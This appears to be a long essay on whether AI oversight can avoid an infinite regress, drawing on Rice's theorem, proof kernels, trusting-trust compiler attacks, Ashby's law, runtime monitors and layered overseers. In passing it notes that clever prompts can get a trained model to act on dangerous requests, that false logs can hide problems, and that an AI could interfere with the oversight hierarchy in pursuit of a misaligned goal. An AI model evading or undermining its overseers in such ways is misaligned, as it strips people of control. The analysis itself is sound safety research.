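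Ashby says his claim of greater practical value is falsifiable. A fair test would run the same robot with and without the third regulator and count how many harmful and harmless actions the regulator blocked. It would also need an independent judge of which actions were harmful, because the regulator's own model can't serve as one.

### From description to test

Recent writing on AI often uses the vocabulary of second-order cybernetics without the ideas that bear on the regress. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* describes a neural network that updates its weights as an example of second-order cybernetics, because the network "observes" its errors through a loss function, the formula that scores them. But a designer normally chooses that formula, and updating the weights doesn't change it. By the paper's standard, almost every neural network in training would be an example of second-order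 cybernetics, including those with no oversight.

*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) gives a more definite design, which arranges AI agents in three layers using Petri nets, diagrams of how separate processes start, wait and share resources. The top layer can change how many processes run at once, and can merge or split groups of agents. The paper likens this layer to von Foerster's observer because it is part of the system it reorganises. Engineers could test whether such a design works better than a fixed one, but they would be testing second-order control. Placing the top layer inside the system does not provide a check on that layer.

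Johnson stays closer to von Foerster in arguing that people are never outside the loop, since AI adapts to them as they adapt to it. The argument is mainly descriptive, but it suggests a test. A developer could ask human raters to grade a fixed set of answers, then grade the same set again after working with a model for several months. A control group that had not used the model would show how much grades drift anyway. If the grades of the model's users drifted further, the system would be changing its overseers, and adding more raters with the same experience would not correct the drift.

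Developers could also test the closed loops themselves. They could check a loop's stability by starting it from several different states, some of them deliberately faulty, and seeing whether it always settles on the same result. They could then check whether that result is right by comparing it with answers they had established separately.

The clearest practical proposal comes from Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician whom Glanville lists among the precursors of second-order cybernetics. Telukunta and colleagues adopt Beer's "algedonic channel", an alarm that bypasses the management hierarchy and sends severe warnings directly to someone with the authority to act. A company can test it by planting a severe fault and timing how long the warning takes to arrive. The channel keeps intermediate overseers from filtering out bad news, but it can carry warnings only about faults that something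 has already detected.

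## Can it be proved that AI supervisors never end the regress?

Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, to argue that no number of AI supervisors, each overseeing the one below, can certify that the AI at the bottom will stay safe. The theorem is beyond dispute, but it does not support this conclusion about any particular overseer. Mathematicians and programmers have faced the same regress, and have reduced what they must take on trust to a base small enough to inspect.

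### Rice's theorem

Suppose a company wants a checker that can read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever delete a user's files. A programmer can defeat the checker by writing a program, Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Contrary deletes files if the checker predicts that it never will, and stops without deleting any if the checker predicts that it will. Either prediction is wrong, so no such checker can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for AI, with a model that misbehaves exactly when a verifier has approved it.

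Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any question about what a program does, provided that some programs do it and others don't. One example is whether a program ever prints the letter X. No method can answer such a question correctly for every program, so mathematicians call it undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how the code is written, such as whether a program is longer than 100 lines, which a checker can answer by counting.

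If someone could define safe behaviour exactly, the theorem would apply to it, because some programs are safe, such as one that stops at once, and others are not, such as one that wipes every disk. Therefore, nobody can write a checker that decides safety for every possible program. But many particular programs are easy to judge. A one-line program that prints "hello" deletes nothing. Even Contrary defeats only the checker it runs, and a different checker could judge it correctly. Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the key word, since the theorem is about deciding safety for an arbitrary program.

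### From one program to a tower

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) had already applied the regress informally to mathematical proofs and software. The chain of checkers typically ends with a single human, whose mind nobody can verify. In his view, this rules out certainty but still allows "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

Yampolskiy also concludes that AI is unverifiable because an AI could serve as a verifier. The same reasoning would make a pocket calculator unverifiable, since people use calculators to check sums.

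Gumbau Mezquita replaces the informal regress argument with a theorem. A "supervisory tower" is a sequence of systems M₀, M₁, M₂, …, where M₀ is the AI to be controlled and each later system has to certify that the one below it has some safety property. The systems can rewrite their own programs, and an update rule determines what each program becomes after one rewrite.

The argument builds on a result about whether a program's next update would preserve its safety status, keeping a safe program safe or an unsafe one unsafe. If the effect of an update depends only on what the program does, Rice's theorem covers this question too. No algorithm can then answer it correctly for every possible program, as long as the update would preserve the status of at least one program and would make at least one safe program unsafe.

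Gumbau Mezquita then argues that an adequate supervisor has to be a general AI. A supervisor that looks at only part of what M₀ does can miss a violation elsewhere. To cover everything, it must be able to represent anything M₀ could compute, which makes it Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The theorem about towers assumes supervisors of this kind, and also assumes that they rewrite themselves under update rules that can make a safe program unsafe. The proof has three steps:

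1. The result about updates applies to each supervisor, so no algorithm can certify in advance that it will still supervise correctly after its next change.
2. A further supervisor, added to certify that one, is also Turing-complete and rewrites itself, so the same difficulty returns one level higher.
3. Every finite tower has a top supervisor with nothing above it, so every certificate about M₀ depends on something uncertified. An infinite tower has no top, but it has no level at which certification becomes possible either.

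Gumbau Mezquita presents the result as a dilemma for scalable oversight, in which any overseer strong enough to detect every violation is too strong to certify.

### Where the proof falls short

Step 1 applies a result about all programs to a single supervisor. Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but an engineer needs the answer only for the overseer they built. The answer for some individual programs may still be impossible to prove, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Neither theorem implies that a purpose-built overseer is one of these programs, and its designer can avoid features that would make a proof hard.

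De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. The AI then proved the converted code correct for every possible input. Rice's theorem rules out a method that would do this for all software, but it did not prevent this proof about one particular program.

The zlib proof also weakens the claim that a simple overseer must be partly blind. To support that claim, Gumbau Mezquita considers an overseer that sees a program's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and constructs an update that changes the behaviour on one input outside the set. This argument is sound for testing, but an overseer can also read the code. If a program's only instruction is to double the whole number it receives, anyone who reads it can see that the result will always be even, without testing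 any inputs.

An overseer doesn't have to be a general AI to be Turing-complete. A short program that runs code in a simple programming language can be Turing-complete, though nobody would call it intelligent.

The argument for powerful supervisors also gives no reason why they should rewrite themselves. A developer can freeze an overseer by fixing its code, its weights and any notes it keeps between tasks. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be given lasting certification, but classes it as narrow AI. That label depends on how "narrow" is defined, since a language model with fixed weights can still review both software and contracts.

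While the overseer stays frozen, the system it oversees may go on changing, and each replacement for the overseer needs a new check. If the replacement starts work before the check is finished, an uncertified overseer is in charge until then. A developer can avoid that by stopping the system until the check is done, but this causes a delay.

The result about updates also does not support the corollary that Gumbau Mezquita draws from it. The corollary is that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next update. The paper's own example contradicts this. A program in the example counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update leaves it able to answer only input 0. No program is safe after that update, so the correct prediction for any safe program is "no", though no algorithm can decide which programs were safe to begin with.

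Other update rules make the prediction impossible in general. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers correctly on input 0, and the update breaks that answer whenever the old version would have run forever on input 1. A method that predicted the result for every safe program would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program ever stops. So the difficulty depends on which updates a developer allows. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem can stop applying if a system is limited to a small, fixed set of changes, though the system loses some of its ability to improve itself.

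The absence of a certificate is not evidence that an overseer will fail. Gumbau Mezquita writes that the result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe", and treats the behaviour of any deployed system as an empirical question. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that a hierarchy of supervisors can make it harder in practice for a failure to go undetected.

### AI that is built to stop

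Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from Rice's theorem. Because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, they want developers to build AI from parts they have proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations between input and output. An agent that calls the network in a loop might never stop, so they propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

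Halting alone doesn't make the problem decidable. A program that checks whether a given whole number violates some conjecture may halt on every input, but finding out whether it will ever report a violation means settling the conjecture. Melo and colleagues get a decidable problem because they also limit the length of the input. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a computer could in principle try them all.

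In practice this soon becomes hopeless. An input of 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues themselves describe a regress of computers, in which checking one finite computer requires a much larger computer, and checking the larger computer requires an even larger one.

Their more practical design is a filter. A "judge function" examines each input together with the model's output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a default that the judge accepts. Developers then have to verify only the judge and the code that applies it, provided the model halts. Simple monitors that watch a system as it runs use the same idea. The design needs an acceptable default for every input, which is easier to provide for a chatbot that can decline to answer than for an autopilot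 in a moving car.

Gumbau Mezquita answers that even if machines are finite and always halt, their safety can be decided only for one fixed system at a time. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, shows that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify an AI across all the finite hardware configurations it might occupy. Checking even one configuration can take more computing than is possible. Chess, for example, is finite, but its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions are too many for any computer to work through.

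The objection about computation is a serious one against any plan to verify a large neural network by trying every input. The objection about all configurations concerns a broader guarantee than most users need. A hospital that installs an AI overseer needs a guarantee only for the machines it uses now and those it may move to later, and it can keep the overseer off a new machine until someone has checked it. Neither objection defeats the filter, which checks outputs one at a time.

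Melo and colleagues say that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned. They also leave open how to write the judge function, which they call the main difficulty in practice.

### Small checkers for large proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs, and its kernel does the final checking. Checking a proof written out in full is routine, even if finding it took great ingenuity. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of code and treats everything that generates proofs as untrusted. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if a faulty tool produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The tool can therefore be an AI whose workings nobody understands. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviewed any of the proofs,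 and bases its trust on the kernel and the statement being proved, "never on the model that produced the proof".

The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof consisted of 175,187 machine-written files with about 17 million lines of code, and was released without an accompanying paper. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

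The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Nobody had to follow the 17 million lines of proof, because the checking relied on a kernel of roughly 5,000 lines.

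Nielsen, a critic of the proof, noticed that its files defined a condition meant to express something geometric simply as "true", and concluded that they contained no proof of the hypothesis. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) rebuilt the files, which took just over 52 hours of computer time, then traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends.

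Nielsen was right about the condition, but adding a trivial step such as "2 = 2" cannot make a valid proof invalid. Schiller lists broader ways such a release could fail: the statement might be the wrong one, someone might have bypassed the kernel, or the kernel and the software around it might be defective. An outside reader can investigate all of these without understanding the mathematics.

The kernel must still be trusted. A bug in it could let someone prove a false statement, and as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, every other statement would then follow. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because a bad proof would pass them all only if each had a bug that accepted it.

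The trusted base can also grow again for the sake of speed. Lean has an option to accept the result of compiled code without a kernel check, which helps with very long calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes an experiment in which a toy checker's compiled library came from an earlier version of its definition, and Lean accepted a proof of a false statement. The paper's main proof uses this option, but in its second proof the kernel performs every check.

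*count-catcher* (2026), a tool that checks answers to counting problems, relies on compiled code in the same way. In a test on more than twelve million generated and altered certificates, it accepted only those with a correct count. The test is good evidence that the tool works, but it is empirical evidence for a part of the trusted base that no proof covers.

An AI overseer could require a proof before allowing an action and have a kernel check it. The regress would stop at the kernel and at the definition of an allowed action. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This objection is fair, and the limitation will be minor for some tasks but make the method impractical for others.

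### The compiler problem

A kernel is a program too, and a compiler has to translate its source code into instructions a machine can run. A corrupt compiler could add something that appears nowhere in that source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how to hide the corruption. He described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and the corrupt compiler would still turn the clean source into another corrupt compiler.

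So it isn't enough to read the source or recompile it with the same compiler. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that someone could use the same trick at a lower level, in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to have been made by compiling its own source with an earlier copy built from the same source. The test has four steps:

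1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. This produces a new compiler, X.
2. X will probably contain different machine instructions from A, because T translates differently. But X should behave as the source dictates.
3. Use X to compile A's source again. This produces another compiler, Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit. If A is honest they should be identical, because both come from the same source through compilers that behave in the same way.

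A match shows that A corresponds to its source, assuming, among other things, that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. A mismatch may come from corruption or from something harmless, such as a recorded date. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

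T can have bugs or even malicious code, as long as it contains no tricks that affect this result. To escape detection, an attacker who had corrupted A would also need to have corrupted T in a compatible way. The regress remains, but the assumption at the end of it is much easier to accept than "this compiler is trustworthy".

Wheeler stresses that the method does not show the source to be harmless. Somebody still has to read it, which is far easier than reading machine instructions. That step is largely missing for a language model, because the closest thing to its source is the training code and data, and nobody can tell from reading those exactly how the trained model will behave. A developer could repeat a training run exactly to show that the weights came from the stated code and data, but would still not know whether the model was a good overseer.

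### What a proof leaves out

A proof leaves out some physical facts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* follows the steps from a specification to a circuit design. Lean's kernel checks the first step, but later steps rely on other automated tools because, in August 2026, no general tool could bring ordinary hardware descriptions into Lean. A proof about an overseer's code also depends on assumptions about the code's surroundings, such as that the system it oversees cannot delete log entries before the overseer reads them.

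The specification is a greater difficulty. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* warns that if a proof assistant's definition of multiplication is wrong, a theorem about multiplication will not mean what it appears to mean. Even a sensible specification may omit something. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement.

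Experts could vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already agreed on what it meant. People don't agree to the same extent on what makes an AI system's action harmful. Suppose a company proves that its overseer blocks every transfer of customer data to an outside address. The proof would hold even if the AI printed the data and had someone mail it, or if the overseer blocked a hospital's urgent request for a patient's records.

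## Must an overseer be as complex as what it oversees?

A proof can show that an overseer follows its rule, but the rule may still cover too few situations. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby published a law that sets a lower limit on how many responses a regulator needs. The law implies that an overseer needs enough variety to handle the differences that call for different responses, and designers can often keep those differences few. Several writers on AI now use the law to argue that only something about as complex as an AI agent can oversee one, which is a broader conclusion than the law supports.

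### Ashby's law in a small table

Variety is the number of different states something can be in, or of different things it can do. Suppose the weather would leave a room at any of nine temperatures, from 16 °C to 24 °C. The room's regulator has three responses: cool the room by one degree, do nothing, or warm it by one degree. The table gives the results, with one good choice for each row in bold.

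| Without control | Cool by 1° | Do nothing | Warm by 1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 16 | **17** |
| 17 | 16 | **17** | 18 |
| 18 | **17** | 18 | 19 |
| 19 | 18 | 19 | **20** |
| 20 | 19 | **20** | 21 |
| 21 | **20** | 21 | 22 |
| 22 | 21 | 22 | **23** |
| 23 | 22 | **23** | 24 |
| 24 | **23** | 24 | 25 |

No response turns two different starting temperatures into the same result, so each column holds nine different numbers. Any one temperature can therefore appear at most three times in the table, once per column. The regulator must pick one entry from each of the nine rows, and no temperature can fill more than three of them, so the results must include at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different temperatures. The choices in bold reach that minimum, so no regulator with the same three responses could do better.

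In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes, V(E), is at least the variety of the disturbances, V(D), minus the variety of the responses, V(R):

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Nine disturbances amount to log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, and three responses amount to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 1.585 bits, or three outcomes. The regulator would need nine responses to hold the room at a single temperature.

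The result depends on each response giving a different outcome for each disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, subtracts a further term, K, for variety that disappears before the regulator acts. If insulation reduced the nine temperatures to three (17, 20 and 23 °C), a regulator that could cool by three degrees, do nothing or warm by three degrees would bring them all to 20 °C. An off switch is the extreme case, where one response deals with every disturbance, because switching off a chatbot has the same result whatever it was about to write.

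The law also does not specify which outcomes are acceptable. Someone who accepts any temperature from 17 °C to 23 °C needs only the original three responses.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made the bolder claim that designing a regulator requires modeling the system, a step previously treated as optional (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In their setup, a system is in a random state S, a regulator responds to S with R, and the outcome Z depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it makes Z as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy of Z, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to report the outcome.

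They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S. The temperature table shows why. If all nine starting temperatures are equally likely, the bolded choices give an outcome entropy of about 1.58 bits. If the regulator instead tossed a coin at 18 °C to decide whether to cool the room to 17 °C or leave it at 18 °C, a fourth outcome would be possible and the entropy would rise to about 1.80 bits.

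Moving probability from the less likely of two outcomes to the more likely one lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It could still choose randomly between responses with the same outcome, but this would not lower the entropy, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to a given state.

This falls well short of showing that a regulator contains a model in the ordinary sense. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the function can be constant, so a regulator that responds identically to every state is optimal in some settings. The essay also includes a borrowed example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F. The thermostat scores well because the theorem's criterion is a predictable outcome, not a desirable one.

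In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. Work on AI still uses the stronger reading. Telukunta and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for an oversight system to contain a model of its agents. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite it for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. The theorem doesn't establish either claim, though both may be sound engineering advice.

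Later writers have tried to prove something closer to the title. Wentworth shows that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a model when it sees its evidence first, can keep only a limited summary, and learns later which of many goals it must serve. The best compact summary then records what the evidence implies about the state of the system. An auditor who takes notes today to answer unknown questions tomorrow is in this position, but a smoke alarm is not. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes another restriction by allowing chance to affect the outcome.

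Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. A regulator is good if it and its environment have a set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once inside. An observer can then interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. In each of its own states, the regulator "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that state.

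But the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Both fit the theorem, so an engineer can't use it to decide how complex to make an overseer.

### The case for a matching overseer

The argument from variety starts with how many different things an AI agent can do. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, or about 66 bits, without counting what it types into each tool. A person who can only approve or reject the finished job has two options, or one bit. Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues from computability theory that a supervisor must be able to represent anything the system could compute.

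Telukunta and colleagues conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", since the variety of agents grows with their number, tools and freedom while a person's stays the same. They set this condition:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here G is the gain from aids such as automatic triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. The aids can also fail. If an AI summariser lets one person cover fifty times as many agents, the summariser is doing most of the oversight, so somebody has to check it.

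They also give a version in terms of entropy, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the overseer's behaviour and A is the agents'. This can't serve as a test, because every overseer passes it. The right-hand side measures how much the overseer's behaviour reveals about the agents', which cannot exceed H(O), the entropy of the overseer's behaviour. For example, an overseer who approves everything without looking passes because both sides are zero.

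An overseer's timing matters as well as the number of responses available to it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which would fail however powerful its heater. Janssen (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI audits in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. If a company oversees its agents only through an audit at a single point in time, that oversight is "in the wrong class", because the agents go on producing new behaviour after the audit.

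Janssen describes this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof, and it is convincing as an application. But it applies only where the audit is the sole oversight, and an audit can have lasting effects. If auditors find that an agent has access to the payroll system for no good reason, and the company removes that access, the protection continues without another audit.

### Reducing the variety of the system

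Removing access lowers the system's variety instead of raising the overseer's. Suppose the agent with ten tools loses the one that makes payments. It still has 9²⁰ possible sequences, or about 63 bits, so by that measure the overseer's task has hardly changed, but none of those sequences includes a payment made with that tool. The raw count is a poor guide to how hard a system is to oversee because it weights harmless and dangerous differences equally.

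Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own narrow credentials, which a gateway checks on every call. They would also set limits on spending and running time in the gateway, because an agent might not follow limits written in its instructions. They would divide a fleet of agents into isolated groups to keep errors from spreading.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A heating system may be able to run at full power but have settings that never use it. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests mainly reduces what it will do. The model may still be able to carry them out, and a cleverly worded request may get it to do so. Taking away a tool restricts an agent more firmly, provided the agent has no other way to get the same result.

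Restricting a subordinate's freedom can make it less useful. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more freedom helps a subordinate deal with unexpected problems but also gives it more ways to work against the organisation. If a delivery company fixed every turn in advance, its drivers could not avoid a closed road.

### What a simple monitor can enforce

A monitor can also restrain an agent that keeps all its tools. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which security policies a program can enforce just by watching a single run and halting it before any step that would break the policy. One such policy is that an agent may not send a message after reading a confidential file. To enforce it, the monitor needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read the file. One bit is enough whether the agent is a ten-line script or the most capable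 AI model, provided every read and every message goes through the monitor.

Schneider showed that this method works only for policies whose violations are visible in a single run, happen at a definite step, and cannot be undone later. The policy that every customer eventually gets a reply does not qualify, because at any moment the reply might still be coming. A deadline would make a failure visible, but halting the agent would not produce the reply.

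Halting is also dangerous for some systems, such as aircraft in flight, so engineers use an arrangement called run-time assurance. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally flies the aircraft. A simple monitor tracks the flight and switches to a simpler, verified backup controller while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller.

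A drone flying towards a wall at a steady 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If a monitor checks once a second, the drone can travel another 10 metres before the next check, so the monitor should start braking whenever the wall is within 20 metres plus some margin. Many flight plans could have brought the drone to that point, but the monitor doesn't need to consider any of them.

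Virgo and colleagues' definition of a good regulator describes what this design requires. The monitor has to act before the drone leaves the set of positions and speeds from which braking will keep it from hitting the wall.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents. If a measure of safety fails to improve within a fixed number of steps, control passes to a fallback policy or a person. Like the default in Melo and colleagues' filter, the fallback has to be acceptable whenever it takes over. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave doctors unable to use either the old database or the new one.

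### Harms that simple monitors miss

Engineers can define a collision with a few measurements, but many harms have no such definition. A monitor that blocks messages to a forbidden address can't detect a lie in a message to a permitted one, or a subtle security flaw in a program that passes its tests. The case for an overseer as complex as what it oversees is strongest for these harms, because recognising them takes some of the knowledge that went into producing them.

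Other harms do not show in any single action. Janssen describes a firm with two agents. One is allowed to read a "deal room" that contains confidential information about companies, and the other is allowed to message the firm's traders. The firm has a serious problem if information from the deal room reaches the traders, but a monitor that checks one action at a time would approve both the reading and the message.

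Schneider and Michael Clarkson later used the term "hyperproperties" for policies that depend on comparing several runs. One such policy requires the traders' messages to be the same whatever the deal room contains. Testing this directly requires knowing what the second agent would have written if the confidential information had been different, but the monitor observes only the run that took place.

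Better records can make the problem easier. If the firm labels deal-room material and tracks everything derived from it, a simple monitor can block labelled content from reaching the traders. Janssen argues that a log can't show whether the barrier held unless it records both the kind of information involved and where it came from. Tracking still fails if a model carries the information internally, if a summary drops the labels, or if a person reads the information on one screen and types it into another. The firm could instead forbid all contact between the two agents' systems, which is easier to enforce but also blocks harmless messages.

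Janssen has designed an experiment to test the argument. One panel of experts would receive a plain log, a second would also see what was derived from what, and a third would see the labels as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions like the one about the deal room, the argument would be wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report gives the plan but no results.

The discrimination at the Etzionis' imaginary bank is also hard to see in any one refusal. Finding it requires comparing many applicants, and Janssen leaves fairness out of the argument because it is a pattern across cases. But the comparison may need only simple statistics, so an overseer with the records can find the pattern even if it is far less sophisticated than the loan program.

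### How control hierarchies cope

People manage organisations much more complex than any one manager can follow, partly by giving higher levels a coarser description and more time. In Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company, a driver deals with the road from second to second, while the company sets routes and schedules and doesn't need to know the position of the steering wheel. Chin and colleagues call the lowest level of decisions operational, the middle level tactical and the highest strategic.

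Wang and colleagues adapt a related idea of Ashby's to AI agents. A fast inner loop keeps the agent on its current goal, for example by repeating the original instructions during a long task. If the agent keeps drifting despite this, a slower outer loop revises the goal or requests human input.

Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, developed in the 1970s, divides an organisation into five functions. Operating units do the work, and a coordinating function keeps them from interfering with one another. A management function allocates resources and holds the units to account, sometimes by inspecting their work directly instead of relying on their reports. The fourth function monitors the outside world and plans ahead, and the fifth sets policy and settles conflicts between present and future needs.

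Filters and amplifiers connect the levels. A filter reduces the variety managers must handle, as when a monthly summary replaces thousands of transactions. An amplifier extends the effect of their decisions, as when a manager writes one spending rule and a gateway applies it to every purchase.

Suppose a fleet of agents takes 200,000 actions a day, and two filters in sequence each forward one case in fifty. The first filter forwards 4,000 cases and the second forwards 80, which a person could review. But if the first filter classifies a dangerous pattern as normal, none of the 80 will contain it.

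Beer's model is also recursive, so every operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. Telukunta and colleagues would therefore have each department oversee its own agents, within limits set for the whole company. This puts the first overseers close to the work they need to understand. It doesn't end the regress, because each department's overseers still answer to the company, and the model has no overseer for the company itself.

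An invented example from Telukunta and colleagues illustrates the value of Beer's alarm channel, which bypasses the filters. An agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and writes its conclusion to a memory that other agents share. The agents start locking accounts and isolating devices. The human team receives thousands of plausible alerts, while the dashboards show every agent working normally. An alarm on the number of locked accounts would warn a senior manager without analysing the agents' reasoning, but someone would have to choose that measure and a sensible threshold in advance.

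The safety engineer Nancy Leveson explains accidents using a hierarchical safety control structure, in which each level places constraints on the level below and receives feedback about how well they work. Governments constrain companies, company managers constrain designers and operators, and operators constrain the physical process. Investigators using this model look for missing constraints or poor feedback at every level, instead of stopping at the part that broke.

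*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, applies this structure to AI. It covers what each level can observe, how well it understands what it observes, how it decides, and what it can do. A company that runs an agent relies heavily on logs, so false logs could hide a problem from it. A regulator might have accurate reports but too few staff to analyse them.

Slow decisions at the top are acceptable only if lower levels can contain a problem in the meantime. Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to develop and may lag behind the technology. A regulator can't respond in time to an agent that does its damage within an hour, but it can require companies to have monitors and working off switches before they deploy such agents.

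The essay also warns that an AI system, unlike a chemical plant, could interfere with any level of the hierarchy above it, either on someone's instructions or in pursuit of a misaligned goal. Automation could weaken oversight even if the AI behaved well, because a company with fewer human researchers would have fewer people who might notice something wrong and report it.

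## Do more levels of AI overseers help?

More levels of AI overseers help when any one of them can catch a fault. But if each level must be sound before anyone can rely on the next, an added level is also another possible point of failure. Most plans for overseeing AI systems more capable than people use this kind of chain. Their success depends on whether narrowing the capability gap between levels lowers the risk of failure more than the extra levels raise it.

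### Any layer or every link

Suppose three AI reviewers read the same change to a hospital's software, and each catches 90% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that a fault gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the same number of checks form a chain. A person checks a small model, the small model checks a medium one, and the medium model checks a large one that will run the software. If each check has a 90% chance of success and one failure ruins everything after it, the whole chain's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Adding a fourth check would lower that to 65.6%, whereas in the first arrangement it would reduce the share of missed faults to 0.01%.

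The chain, at 72.9%, may still be the best option, for example if a person checking the large model directly would succeed only half the time. Designers can also combine the two structures by using two independent 90% checks at each link. This would make each link 99% reliable and the three-link chain 97% reliable, though the gain would be much smaller if the checkers shared a blind spot.

### Three proposals from 2018

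In 2018, researchers proposed three ways to build a stronger overseer from a weaker one.

Recursive reward modelling extends the method behind RLHF, in which human feedback trains a reward model and the reward model trains an agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that each trained agent should help people evaluate the next. The first agent learns from human feedback alone (see the survey *AI Alignment*, 2023). For example, someone who can't judge a 10,000-line program might first train an agent to find and explain failing tests, then use its reports to train a second agent to write programs.

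Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn accurately enough what users want, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because a bare answer gives the evaluator little to examine, and suggest also asking for an explanation. The chain also requires the test-finding agent to be thorough, because if it overlooks a kind of bug, the program-writing agent may learn that such bugs are acceptable.

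Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, builds a training signal for a hard problem out of solutions to easier parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version:

1. A person answers questions with a model's help, for instance by giving it parts of each question.
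2. Developers train the model to imitate the answers that the person and the model produced together.
3. The person works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

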